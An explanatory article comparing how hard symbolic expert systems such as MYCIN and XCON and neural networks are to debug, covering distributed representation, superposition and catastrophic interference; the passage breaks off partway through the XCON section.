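# Why neural networks are harder to debug than physical symbol systems, and how far the claim holds

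## Symbol systems, neural networks and what it means to debug them

In artificial intelligence, a physical symbol system keeps its knowledge in explicit expressions, such as if-then rules, that a person can read and change one at a time. The knowledge in a neural network is stored in weights, which are numbers that a training procedure sets automatically. A large network has billions of them or more. People often claim that neural networks are harder to debug, meaning that the cause of a fault is harder to find and fix.

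### Physical symbol systems

In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) defined a physical symbol system as a machine that produces an evolving collection of symbol structures. The symbols are physical patterns, such as patterns of charge in a computer's memory. They combine into structures called expressions, which the machine's processes create, modify, copy and destroy.

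An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry that process out. So a stored rule is both data that a programmer can print out and rewrite and an instruction that the system can follow. Newell and Simon also required that expressions stay as they are until something explicitly modifies or deletes them, and that the system have processes for modifying any expression in arbitrary ways. These requirements matter to anyone who has to repair such a system.

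On this definition, almost any general-purpose computer closely resembles a physical symbol system, even when it is running a neural network. Rule-based programs and neural networks therefore differ in the level at which they represent knowledge. In a rule-based program, the symbols stand for things a person can name, like a symptom or a chess piece. A weight in a network is also a pattern in memory, but it usually has no such meaning by itself.

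Newell and Simon used this definition to propose the physical symbol system hypothesis, that such systems have the "necessary and sufficient" means for general intelligence. By "necessary" they meant that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. By "sufficient" they meant that people can organise any large enough physical symbol system to show general intelligence. They presented the hypothesis as an empirical generalisation, like the doctrine that living things consist of cells, and accepted that it could be false.

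The physical symbol system hypothesis is about what intelligence requires, while the claim about debugging is about which systems people can repair. Neither settles whether the other is true. A generally intelligent network that did not rely on symbols would refute the hypothesis, but it could still be very hard to debug. Symbols could also be necessary for intelligence even if every large symbol system were practically impossible to debug.

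Newell and Simon came closer to the engineering claim when they said that programs are not "black boxes", because people designed them and can open them up. They argued that nobody has to build a hundred copies of a theorem prover to show statistically that it fails to control its search, since a few runs and a look at the program are enough to find the flaw. But this remark was about experimental method in computer science and is not part of the hypothesis.

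### Rules and the engine that applies them

The most familiar way to build a practical symbol system is with production rules. Each rule pairs a condition with an action to take when the condition holds. The collection of rules is the rule base, and a separate store holds the facts of the current case. A general-purpose program called the inference engine compares the rules' conditions with the stored facts, picks a rule whose condition holds, carries out its action (typically adding a new fact) and repeats until no rule applies. Some engines, such as the one in MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, work backwards from a possible conclusion, looking for rules that would establish it. In both cases, the knowledge of the subject is in the rules, so the same engine can be used for other subjects.

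A very small task shows what this looks like. Exclusive-or takes two inputs, each on or off, and its output should be on when exactly one of them is on. With the output off to begin with, two rules do the job:

- Rule 1: IF the first input is on AND the second input is off, THEN turn the output on.
- Rule 2: IF the first input is off AND the second input is on, THEN turn the output on.

Suppose both inputs are on. The engine tests Rule 1, whose second condition fails, and then Rule 2, whose first condition fails, so the output correctly stays off. A record of those tests fully explains the system's answer.

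### Units, weights and training

Neural networks are about as old as symbolic programs, and for a while the two schools looked equally promising. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, describe how the schools came to compete for the same funding. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who ran a symbolic laboratory at MIT, attacked Frank Rosenblatt's early networks in a 1969 book, and by 1970 network research had shrunk to a few poorly funded efforts. It revived in the 1980s as connectionism, with better training methods.

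A network consists of simple computing units joined by connections. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the standard description of one unit. It multiplies each input x by the weight w on that connection, adds up the results and adds a constant, the bias b:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

It then passes z through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation, which goes to other units or out of the network as the answer. One common function is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Another, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The activations change with every input, while the weights and biases stay fixed after training.

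Minsky and Papert proved that a single unit of Rosenblatt's type cannot compute exclusive-or. If one plots the four possible inputs as the corners of a square, such a unit can only draw a straight line and answer "on" for one side of it. The two corners where exclusive-or is on lie diagonally opposite each other, and no straight line separates them from the other two. The remedy is a hidden unit, one that stands between the input and the output. Jurafsky and Martin show a solution with two of them, h₁ and h₂:

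h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂)

When one input is on, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the output y is 1. When both are on, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so y is 2 − 2 = 0. This network is easy to follow because a person chose the weights so that h₁ counts the inputs that are on and h₂ detects when both are on and the count must be cancelled.

In practice nobody chooses the weights. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, set out the training procedure that made hidden units practical, and its descendants still train networks today. It needs a set of examples, each pairing an input with a target t, the output wanted for that input. The program feeds an example forward through the network and compares the output o with the target, measuring the error as half the squared difference, E = ½(t − o)², summed over the output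 units. It then works backwards from the output, calculating for every weight how a small change in that weight would change the error. Finally it moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

Δw = −η ∂E/∂w

Here η is the learning rate, which controls the size of the step. The method is called gradient descent because it amounts to walking downhill on a surface whose height is the error. The program repeats the cycle many times over the examples, and nobody decides at any point what a particular weight should stand for.

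The starting weights are small random numbers. If they were all equal, hidden units with the same connections would receive identical corrections and could never learn to compute different things. Because the starting weights are random, two training runs on the same examples can end with different weights that compute the same function.

Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on exclusive-or hundreds of times. One of them, with a single hidden unit h and direct connections from the inputs to the output, reached a solution after 558 sweeps through the four input patterns. Its weights, written out in full, are:

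h = σ(2.2 − 6.4x₁ − 6.4x₂)

y = σ(6.3 − 4.2x₁ − 4.2x₂ − 9.4h)

Working through the arithmetic gives these activations:

| First input | Second input | Hidden unit h | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

The outputs are not exactly 0 and 1 because a sigmoid reaches those values only with infinitely large weights. Rumelhart and colleagues typically trained towards 0.1 and 0.9 instead.

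The symbol system has two rules to read, while the network has seven numbers, none of which matches either rule or any row of the table. Rumelhart and colleagues still worked out what the numbers do together. The positive bias keeps the output on by default. The hidden unit comes on only when neither input is on, and it then turns the output off. When both inputs are on, their direct connections turn the output off. The network therefore computes "on, unless neither or both inputs are on", which describes exclusive-or correctly but differs from the two rules. Rumelhart and colleagues had also drawn up a network of the same shape by hand, but its hidden unit came on when both inputs were on, roughly the reverse of what training produced.

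Larger networks cannot always be read this way. Dreyfus and Dreyfus write that hidden units may correspond to features a person could recognise, but they need not.

### Distributed representation

The simplest way to store concepts in a network is to give each one its own unit. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls this a local representation and notes that it is easy to understand because the structure of the network mirrors the structure of the knowledge. Trained networks mostly use distributed representations instead. According to course slides from the University of Toronto, many neurons represent each concept in a distributed representation, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

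A second experiment by Rumelhart and colleagues shows this on a small scale. They trained a network to reproduce eight different patterns at its output after passing them through only three hidden units, too few for one unit per pattern. The network learned a different combination of activations across the three units for each pattern. The code for the third pattern was 1, 1, 0 and the code for the fourth was 1, 1, 1. The middle unit was on for four of the eight patterns, so someone who saw only that unit come on could not tell which pattern was present. The code also included intermediate values, such as 0.5, 0, 0 for the first pattern. Training often found a plain binary code for this task, but not in this run.

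Sharing units can help a network generalize. Hinton pointed out in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* that when training changes the weights to take in something new about one concept, the change also affects what the network holds about other concepts with similar activity patterns. A network that has learned a fact about one kind of bird may then give sensible answers about a similar bird without separate training. However, someone who wants to correct a single fact has to change weights that the network also uses for other things.

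### Debugging and where a fault can lie

Debugging, for either kind of system, comes down to five steps:

1. Notice that the system has done something wrong.
2. Reproduce the wrong behaviour, so that it can be studied.
3. Localise the cause, that is, find the part of the system responsible.
4. Repair that part.
5. Check that the repair worked and that nothing else broke.

Rumelhart and colleagues' exclusive-or experiments illustrate all of these steps. Twice, a network with two hidden units got stuck. It answered correctly when both inputs were off and when only the first was on, but gave 0.5, neither on nor off, whenever the second input was on. The error is easy to reproduce because a network of this type with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input. The cause was visible in the weights. The second input switched on both hidden units, and their effects on the output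 cancelled exactly. More training with the same settings only made the weights larger, but a learning rate of 0.5 or above, instead of 0.25, got the network unstuck. The last step, checking the fix, requires trying only four inputs in a network this small. A system that has to deal with any sentence or any photograph can't be tested on every input, so the check has to rely on a sample.

A fault in a network can lie in the training program, in the training data or in the learned weights.

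The training program is the code that prepares the data, builds the network and adjusts the weights. People write it, and their mistakes in it are often hard to notice. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022), in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, report that only a fraction of the bugs in such programs cause a crash. Most are errors of logic or configuration that let the program run to the end and produce a worse model. A wrong answer from the model doesn't show that the program has a bug, because every model makes some errors even when the code is right. Ben Braiek and Khomh built a tool that checks whether expected properties hold before, during and after training, and they tried it on deliberately broken programs and on 20 real ones from Stack Overflow and GitHub. This is ordinary software debugging, because the fault is in a line of code or a setting that a programmer can change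 once they find it.

Faults in the data are different, because a correct program can still give a bad result. If somebody labels the fourth exclusive-or example "on" by mistake, correct code will train a network that fits the examples well and therefore computes inclusive-or, in which the output is on when either input or both are on. A person can spot the bad label at a glance among four examples, but with millions, finding the bad labels behind a particular wrong answer is itself a search problem.

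Even with correct code and data, training can produce weights that don't do what the designers wanted, as the stuck network shows. A better learning rate fixed that network, so the problem could also be classed as one of configuration. A good test score doesn't guarantee the right weights either. Ben Braiek and Khomh cite work by D'Amour and colleagues on models that scored equally well on held-out test data but behaved in unexpectedly different ways in real use.

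A rule-based system divides up similarly. Its inference engine is ordinary code, and few people would argue that debugging it differs in kind from debugging a training program. The dispute is about the parts that hold each system's knowledge, which are the rule base in a rule-based system and the learned weights and their training data in a neural network.

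## The case that neural networks are harder to debug

The best argument for the claim is that a wrong answer is easier to trace in a rule-based system. The system can list the rules behind the answer, and a person can check them one at a time until they find that one is wrong or missing. A trained network can't produce such a list, because its weights don't stand for separate statements. Changing the weights to correct one answer also tends to change other answers.

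### A debugging session with MYCIN

MYCIN was a program that used a doctor's answers to its questions about a patient with an infection to infer which bacteria were probably responsible and recommend antibiotics. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program that let a medical expert find and fix faults in MYCIN's rules without knowing how to program. TEIRESIAS kept a detailed record of what MYCIN did during a consultation and used it to guide the expert towards the fault.

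In Davis's example, MYCIN named *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as the likely causes of a patient's bloodstream infection. The expert accepted *E. coli* but rejected *Pseudomonas*, and pointed out that two other bacteria, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a type of *Proteus*, were missing. TEIRESIAS started with the name that should not have been there and displayed the rule that had produced it:

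- Rule 184: IF the category of the organism is unknown AND it is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) AND it is rod-shaped AND it can live with or without oxygen, THEN there is weak evidence (0.3) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

The expert thought the rule was correct but should not have applied to this patient, because MYCIN should have concluded that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. To find out why it had not, TEIRESIAS displayed the two rules that could have led to that conclusion, Rules 050 and 116, and marked the condition on which each had failed. Rule 050 applied only to infections caught in hospital, and Rule 116 applied only when the staining test result was unknown. The expert confirmed that both rules were correct and that neither should have applied here, which meant that a rule was missing.

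The expert then typed one in. After some editing it read:

- Rule 383: IF the patient has a primary bloodstream infection AND the sample came from a site that is normally sterile AND the organism entered through the gut, THEN there is strong evidence (0.8) that its category is Enterobacteriaceae.

TEIRESIAS suggested the condition about the gut. It had compiled statistics on patterns in the existing rules, and most of the rules about an organism's category that mentioned the infection and the site also mentioned how the organism had entered the body. It was much worse at interpreting English. It had turned the expert's first two lines into four conditions, most of them wrong, and the expert needed a few commands to correct them.

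Finally, TEIRESIAS reran the consultation using the doctor's saved answers. All three errors were gone, because a single missing rule had caused them all. Now that MYCIN had the category, Rule 184 no longer applied, and another rule that had failed without it succeeded and named *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*.

Davis had planted the bug by deleting a rule from MYCIN's rule base, along with every reference to it, and had chosen a rule whose absence would demonstrate many of TEIRESIAS's features. So the session shows how the method works when one rule is missing and the others involved are right, but not how often real faults are like that.

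### What the method assumes

Davis stated the main assumption openly, that the knowledge can be separated from the inference engine. The expert corrected only the rules and assumed the engine had no bugs. If an expert thought an answer was wrong but could find no error in the reasoning, TEIRESIAS let them report this as a last resort, since the fault might be in the engine. The expert also had to understand roughly how the engine worked to follow the record. Davis acknowledged that the separation is never complete, because the way an engine uses rules strongly influences what people write in them.

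The method also needs rules that make sense on their own. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, a retrospective chapter on the project, MYCIN's builders wrote that they meant each rule to be a chunk of knowledge that people could use, understand or modify independently of the others. They connected this goal with John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, who argued in a 1958 paper that people should be able to modify an intelligent program by stating new facts to it, without reprogramming it.

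MYCIN only partly achieved this, and its rule base also had maintenance problems. The builders noted, for example, that the rules looked the same whether they expressed a definition, a cause or a chance correlation at one hospital. An expert could see that MYCIN had used a rule without being able to tell from the rule what justified it.

Still, where the assumptions hold, they make it much easier to find a fault. Davis compared two ways of asking an expert for help. One is to ask what a program should know about a patient. The other is to show the expert a mistake, with the facts of the case and all the knowledge the program used, and ask what the expert knows that would have prevented it. The second question is far easier to answer. In the example, the record narrowed the problem from a wrong diagnosis to a missing rule that would conclude "Enterobacteriaceae" for this patient.

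The record was less helpful for checking the repair. Rerunning the consultation showed that the new rule, Rule 383, worked for one patient without bad side effects. It could still have given wrong answers for other patients, and only testing it on more cases would have revealed that.

### What a network's record contains

Suppose a neural network, trained on the records of past patients, made the same mistake. An engineer could record even more than TEIRESIAS did, including every weight and activation. But each entry would be arithmetic, in which a unit added up its weighted inputs and passed on the result. No entry would correspond to "the category is unknown" unless a unit happened to represent that, and no single weight would correspond to Rule 184. The engineer would have a complete record of how the network calculated "*Pseudomonas*" but might still have no idea what was wrong with its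 representation of the patient.

Hinton and colleagues explained in 1986 why no one can point to the place where a network with distributed representations keeps a particular item. The pattern for an item exists only while it is active. The network stores connection strengths that can recreate the pattern, and each connection helps to store many patterns.

Hinton and colleagues illustrated this with a network that linked 20 three-letter words to their meanings. It had 30 input units for the letters, 20 middle units and 30 output units for elements of meaning. Each word involved many middle units, and each middle unit took part in many words. After long training, the network produced the right meaning 99.9% of the time. When they removed one middle unit, the error rate typically rose slightly for several words, and no single word was lost. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made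 140 errors, and in 83 of them its output was exactly the meaning of another word.

Davis removed one rule from MYCIN, and Hinton's group removed one middle unit from a working neural network. Without the rule, MYCIN made errors that an expert could trace step by step to the gap. Without the unit, the network made occasional errors on several words, and many of these looked like ordinary confusions between words. No single wrong answer showed that the unit was missing. An engineer with a copy of the intact network could find the difference in seconds, but when a fault comes from training, there is no intact copy to compare.

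### Neurons that respond to several things

A network would still be fairly easy to inspect if each of its units, or neurons, stood for one recognisable thing. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, clearly correspond to features such as curves. But such neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

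Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. A neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If the second neuron is active when the model makes a mistake, an engineer can't tell from that alone which of the four the model has detected.

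The modern explanation for such neurons comes largely from Elhage and colleagues, although others had suggested it before. They call it superposition: a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being written in French. The activations of n neurons can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with n dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction, and the point shifts in that direction when the feature is present. If all the directions are at right angles to each other, one can read off each feature without picking up any of the others. But a space with n dimensions has at most n such directions, for example two on a flat surface.

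Many more directions fit if they only have to be nearly at right angles. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how much they overlap, from 0 for directions at right angles to 1 for identical ones. If a network can tolerate cosines up to some small fixed limit, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with n. The drawback is interference, which means that reading one feature also picks up a little of every other feature present. When features are sparse, with only a few of the many possible ones present at a time, interference is low, and a nonlinear function such as ReLU can filter out much of it.

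Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks. One network had to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

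The interference in the pentagon is easy to calculate. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and the others are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.81. Suppose that every direction has length 1 and that only the first feature is present, with a value of 1. Reading along the five directions in order gives 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A ReLU turns the negative numbers into 0, and a bias of −0.31 before the ReLU also removes the two false readings of 0.31. The bias reduces the correct reading from 1 to 0.69, but it is still clear which feature is present.

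When the first and third features are both present, the network computes 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 for each of them. For the second feature, which lies between them and is absent, it computes 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. After the bias and the ReLU, only the second feature remains. The two activations are exactly what the second feature would produce alone at a value of 0.62, so inspecting them cannot reveal the mistake. If each feature is absent nine times out of ten, independently of the others, this pair occurs on only one input in a hundred. The network can therefore do well on average and still make an error that is very hard to trace.

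The pentagon also shows why neurons can be polysemantic. If each coordinate belonged to one neuron, and the first neuron's axis lay along the first feature, the readings above would also be that neuron's responses to the five features, so it would respond to all of them to some degree. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that the architecture fixes the neurons' axes, training determines the directions of the features, and nothing guarantees that the two match.

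Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far their results carried over to real networks. Superposition is also not the only possible cause of polysemantic neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that neurons also respond to several features if the features' directions are at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neurons' axes.

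Bricken and colleagues found another reason a neuron can respond to more than one feature. Suppose a network has a single on-or-off neuron and four features, exactly one of which is present at a time, and each feature calls for a different next word. If the neuron turns on only for the first feature, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three words. Its average cross-entropy loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for two of the features, the network always has to guess between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes two features, even though there is no superposition.

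In 2026, researchers still disagreed about how much of what they see in real networks comes from superposition. The answer matters because a change of coordinates would give each feature its own axis if the features are only rotated, but not if they are in superposition, because there are then more features than axes. An engineer who looks at one neuron at a time will get the same confusing readings in either case. Shi and colleagues add that usually nobody knows what a trained network's features are, so researchers have to estimate them before they can read them. MYCIN's expert never had this problem, because people had chosen terms like "category" and "gram-negative" when they wrote the rules.

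### Whether a description in words can be complete

Even a researcher who knew all of a network's features might not be able to write down rules that describe the network exactly. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) distinguished two levels of description. The conceptual level uses the concepts that people consciously use when they think about a task, and the subconceptual level uses the activations of individual units. The networks Smolensky had in mind use distributed representations, in which a concept is a pattern across many units. The rules for how single units affect each other are simple and exact, but the ways whole patterns affect each other are complicated, and an analyst can usually calculate them only approximately.

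Smolensky therefore proposed that a complete, formal and precise description is generally practical only at the subconceptual level, and that any description in ordinary concepts will be incomplete, informal or approximate. One of his examples was a network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland had trained to produce the past tense of English verbs. A person would describe the task as turning "go" into "went", but the network represents "go" as a large pattern of sound features, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". On Smolensky's view, an exact account of the network's errors would have to refer to those features.

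If Smolensky was right, a record like the one TEIRESIAS displayed could only approximate what a network does, and a fault might lie in the part that the approximation misses. But his proposal was a hypothesis about human intuition, which he thought such networks might model. He aimed to state the hypothesis clearly and left the case for it to other work. An approximate description can also be enough for a repair. The trained exclusive-or network described earlier gives 0.88 where the ideal answer is 1, so "on, unless neither or both inputs are on" only approximates what it computes, but that description would work very well for most debugging.

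Michael McCloskey made a related point about explanation in *Networks and Theories* (1991), in response to psychologists who used networks to explain how people think. He argued that a network is neither a theory nor a simulation of a theory. On this view, a network that learned to read words aloud and made the same sorts of mistakes as people would not by itself explain how people read.

To simulate a theory, a programmer writes a program that follows it, so the program's successes and failures count for or against the theory. With a network trained to read aloud, it is much less clear what has been tested. Its success may depend on the researcher's idea about reading, but also on the number of units, the learning procedure or other choices that the idea doesn't mention. Someone has to analyse the trained network to find out which. Until then, the researcher can't explain how either people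 or the network read aloud. However, McCloskey thought that networks could help people develop theories.

An engineer with a faulty neural network can look up every weight, but the weights don't show how the network performs its task. With MYCIN, by contrast, people had to put the medical reasoning into words before the program could do anything.

According to Goldsmith (1998), the psychologist Mark Seidenberg answered McCloskey's kind of argument by borrowing the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between descriptive and explanatory theories. A descriptive theory gives a systematic account of a set of experimental findings, while an explanatory theory derives them from more general principles. A network might help with explanation even if nobody can restate its workings as rules. This seems a reasonable defence of networks in psychology, but it doesn't help much with debugging. General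 principles of learning may explain why networks tend to make a certain kind of mistake, but someone fixing a particular mistake needs to know which weights or training examples produced it.

### Why correcting one answer changes others

An engineer might give up on explaining a wrong answer and just try to correct it. MYCIN's expert could do this by typing in a rule, but McCarthy thought that networks had no equivalent. Smolensky had criticised rule-based programs as too brittle to match human expertise. In *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)* (1988), McCarthy replied that connectionism seemed to deal with only one kind of brittleness, and not with a lack of "elaboration tolerance", his term for the ability to take in new facts without a rebuild. People can now type new facts and instructions into a language model, but these work only while they are part of the model's input.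 Removing the fault itself requires changing the model's weights.

The simplest possible network shows what can go wrong. Take a single linear unit, with no bias and no nonlinear function. An input p is a list of numbers, the weights w are another list of the same length, and the output is w · p, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Suppose the output for p is wrong and has to change by an amount e. The smallest change in the weights that achieves this is

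Δw = e p / |p|²

where |p|² is short for p · p. This is also the direction in which gradient descent moves the weights when it trains on p alone. To check that it works, multiply by p: the output changes by e(p · p)/|p|², which is e. But the unit uses the same weights for every other input. For another input q, the output changes by

Δw · q = e (p · q) / |p|²

This is zero only if p · q is zero, meaning the two inputs are at right angles. Otherwise the correction also affects q, and the effect grows as the inputs overlap more.

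For example, let the weights be (1, 0.5), and let p be (1, 0) and q be (0.6, 0.8). The output is 1 for both. Suppose 1 is the right answer for q, but the answer for p should be −1. Then e is −2, the weights change by (−2, 0), and the new weights are (−1, 0.5).

| Input | Output before the correction | Output after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| p = (1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| q = (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | −0.2 |
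| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The correction fixed the output for p but made the output for q wrong, when it had been right. The output for (0, 1) didn't change, because that input is at right angles to p. Weights of (−1, 2) would have fixed p and kept the output for q at 1, but the engineer would have had to know in advance that q's output needed to stay the same. Those weights would also have raised the output for (0, 1) from 0.5 to 2.

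Rules can also affect each other. When MYCIN's expert added Rule 383, Rule 184 stopped applying and another rule started to apply. But these effects went through a named fact, the organism's category, and anyone reading the rules could see which ones mentioned it. In the linear unit, the correction affects every input that overlaps with p, whatever the input means, and in a large network nobody has a list of those inputs.

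Researchers knew early on that simple networks had this problem. A 1988 chapter in *Perspectives in Memory Research* lists interference between stored items, especially related ones, among the severe limitations of linear memory models. The formula doesn't apply exactly to networks with hidden units, because a correction also changes their internal patterns. But those networks also share weights between inputs, and experiments soon showed that interference could be much worse than people had assumed.

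### Catastrophic interference

McCloskey and Neal Cohen published the best-known of these experiments in 1989. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes it. They first trained a standard network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1 (1 + 1 to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that include a 2, without going back over the first set.

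Within one to five rounds of training on the new sums, the network's accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of the old sums right. Roger Ratcliff found similar effects in networks of other types and sizes.

People also forget old material when they learn something new, but much more gradually. Barnes and Underwood had people learn pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives, then learn new adjectives for the same syllables, and found that memory for the old pairs faded slowly. When McCloskey and Cohen later imitated this experiment with a network, its memory for the old pairs vanished. They noted that researchers had known all along that new learning disrupts old knowledge in distributed networks, but had sometimes described the effect as mild or easy to avoid. Both they and Ratcliff suggested that the disruption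 occurs because the network uses a single set of weights for everything.

The figures overstate the loss in one respect. The early studies counted an old item as forgotten if the network's output was no longer close enough to the right answer. French reports that Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long the network took to relearn the old material, and that it often did so very quickly. Much of the knowledge could therefore still be in the weights, even though the network could not produce it. Later work found that this was not always the case. Other researchers found that if the network had first trained on a random sample of examples from a subject with a lot of regular structure, interference disappeared.

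The experiment was also very small, and nobody would now try to teach a network arithmetic in two separate blocks. But someone who corrects a fault by training a network only on the right answer is doing what McCloskey and Cohen did in the second half of their experiment. Larger networks have the same problem. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review of the field, deep networks still tend to forget earlier learning when they are trained on something new.

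### The same overlap as a strength

Hinton and colleagues had already replied to much of this in 1986. They agreed that storing one item in a distributed network affects others, but argued that this is usually good because it lets the network generalize. In their example, a network that learns chimpanzees like onions will also tend to link gorillas to onions. In the formula above, p would be the pattern for chimpanzees and q the pattern for gorillas, and the spillover would be the inference that gorillas like onions. People call the same effect interference when the items are unrelated and it does harm.

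They also expected the harm to be limited. They argued that if training changes very many weights very slightly, the changes add up for the new item but mostly cancel out for unrelated ones. This argument doesn't hold for McCloskey and Cohen's sums, because sums that share a digit are similar inputs with different answers, so similarity is a poor guide to what the network should do.

Spreading knowledge across a network also helps it tolerate damage. The word network lost very little when one of its middle units was removed, whereas MYCIN made three mistakes on one patient because a single rule was missing. Hinton and colleagues also damaged the word network more severely by adding random noise to all the connections of the middle units, which cut its accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. When they retrained it, it recovered much faster than it had originally learned. They then left a few words out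 of the retraining, and the network got substantially better at those words too, even though the words and meanings had been paired at random. Every word depended on all the damaged weights, so retraining on some words helped to repair the rest. If a rule is deleted from MYCIN, someone has to notice that it is missing and write it again.

This is a good reason to use distributed networks, but it doesn't make them easier to debug. A system that keeps working after damage also gives less warning that something is wrong. And the untrained words recovered only because random noise had pushed the weights away from a nearly perfect solution, and retraining brought them back. A network that has learned something false from its training data may have no earlier correct state to return to.

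It is also hard to keep the benefits of overlap without the drawbacks. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that giving every item a pattern at right angles to all the others prevents interference altogether, but the network then no longer generalizes from one item to another. Most early attempts to prevent catastrophic forgetting reduced the overlap only partly, for example by letting just a few hidden units be active at a time. French reports that these networks forgot less, but that the sparser patterns also made them worse at handling new examples and at telling examples apart.

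## The case that large symbol systems are just as hard to debug

MYCIN had about 500 rules, and the expert who repaired it with TEIRESIAS needed to look at only a few of them. Sceptics reply that the repair was easy because the rule base was small and used words the expert already knew, and that the use of symbols mattered little. If they are right, a symbol system big enough to do the work of a large neural network would be just as hard to fix. Nobody has built such a system, but one company maintained a rule base more than ten times the size of MYCIN's, and its experience gives some idea of what happens as rule bases grow.

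### The growth of XCON

XCON was an expert system that Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to configure the computers it sold. DEC let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most orders were one of a kind, and somebody had to add any missing parts and work out where everything would go. John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, started building the program at the end of 1978 under the name R1. In the paper *R1*, McDermott (1980) wrote that refining and extending such a system's knowledge was "quite easy".

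The early results supported this. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott describes a trial in late 1979 in which six experts checked the program's work on 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. In the five months before the trial, the rule base had grown from about 250 rules to about 750. McDermott found new rules easy to add once he had got the knowledge from the experts. Each rule stated the situations it applied to, so he didn't have to find the right place for it in a long sequence of steps.

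DEC began using the program regularly in January 1980, and it kept growing. By November 1983 it had about 3,300 rules and 5,500 component descriptions, according to Kube-Dojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an online history that draws on a 1984 retrospective by Judith Bachant and McDermott. Keeping the program correct took a permanent staff. Developers tested new releases, and former configuration specialists served as mentors, reviewing the program's output and reporting its mistakes. The staff could still repair the rule base, and wrong or missing rules could become rare, but new products and missing component descriptions kept causing problems.

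By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that about half of them changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) called the maintenance problem a "nightmare".

These figures show that readable rules didn't keep maintenance easy, but they don't measure debugging directly. Many of the changes probably reflected new hardware rather than faults, and a neural network would have needed retraining for the same reason.

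### How rules get in each other's way

McDermott wrote the first version of R1 in OPS4, a language for production rules. All the rules share a working memory, which holds the facts about the order and the partly finished configuration. Whenever a rule acts, it changes working memory and therefore which rules can apply next. The rules don't call each other by name, so a programmer who changes what one rule writes has to find every other rule that depends on it.

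McDermott published an English version of one rule with eight conditions. It applied when the program was putting circuit boards into slots, had chosen a board for connecting terminals and had found enough free slots of the right type, but had not yet assigned the board any space on the cabinet's panel. The rule then started the task of checking for panel space. It is easy to read, but it doesn't show which rules chose the board or which ones will do the checking.

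Often the conditions of several rules hold at once. If one rule matches all the facts that another matches and some more besides, OPS4 picks the one that matches more, on the assumption that it is a special case. R1 relied heavily on this. For example, each task had a rule for deciding that the task was finished, and in the first version these rules worked only because OPS4 left them until last. A simplified pair shows how:

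- Rule A: IF the current task is placing boards, THEN end the task.
- Rule B: IF the current task is placing boards AND a board is waiting AND a slot is free, THEN put the board in the slot.

Read on its own, Rule A would end the task before it began, but Rule B runs first as long as there is a board and a slot, because it matches everything that Rule A matches and more.

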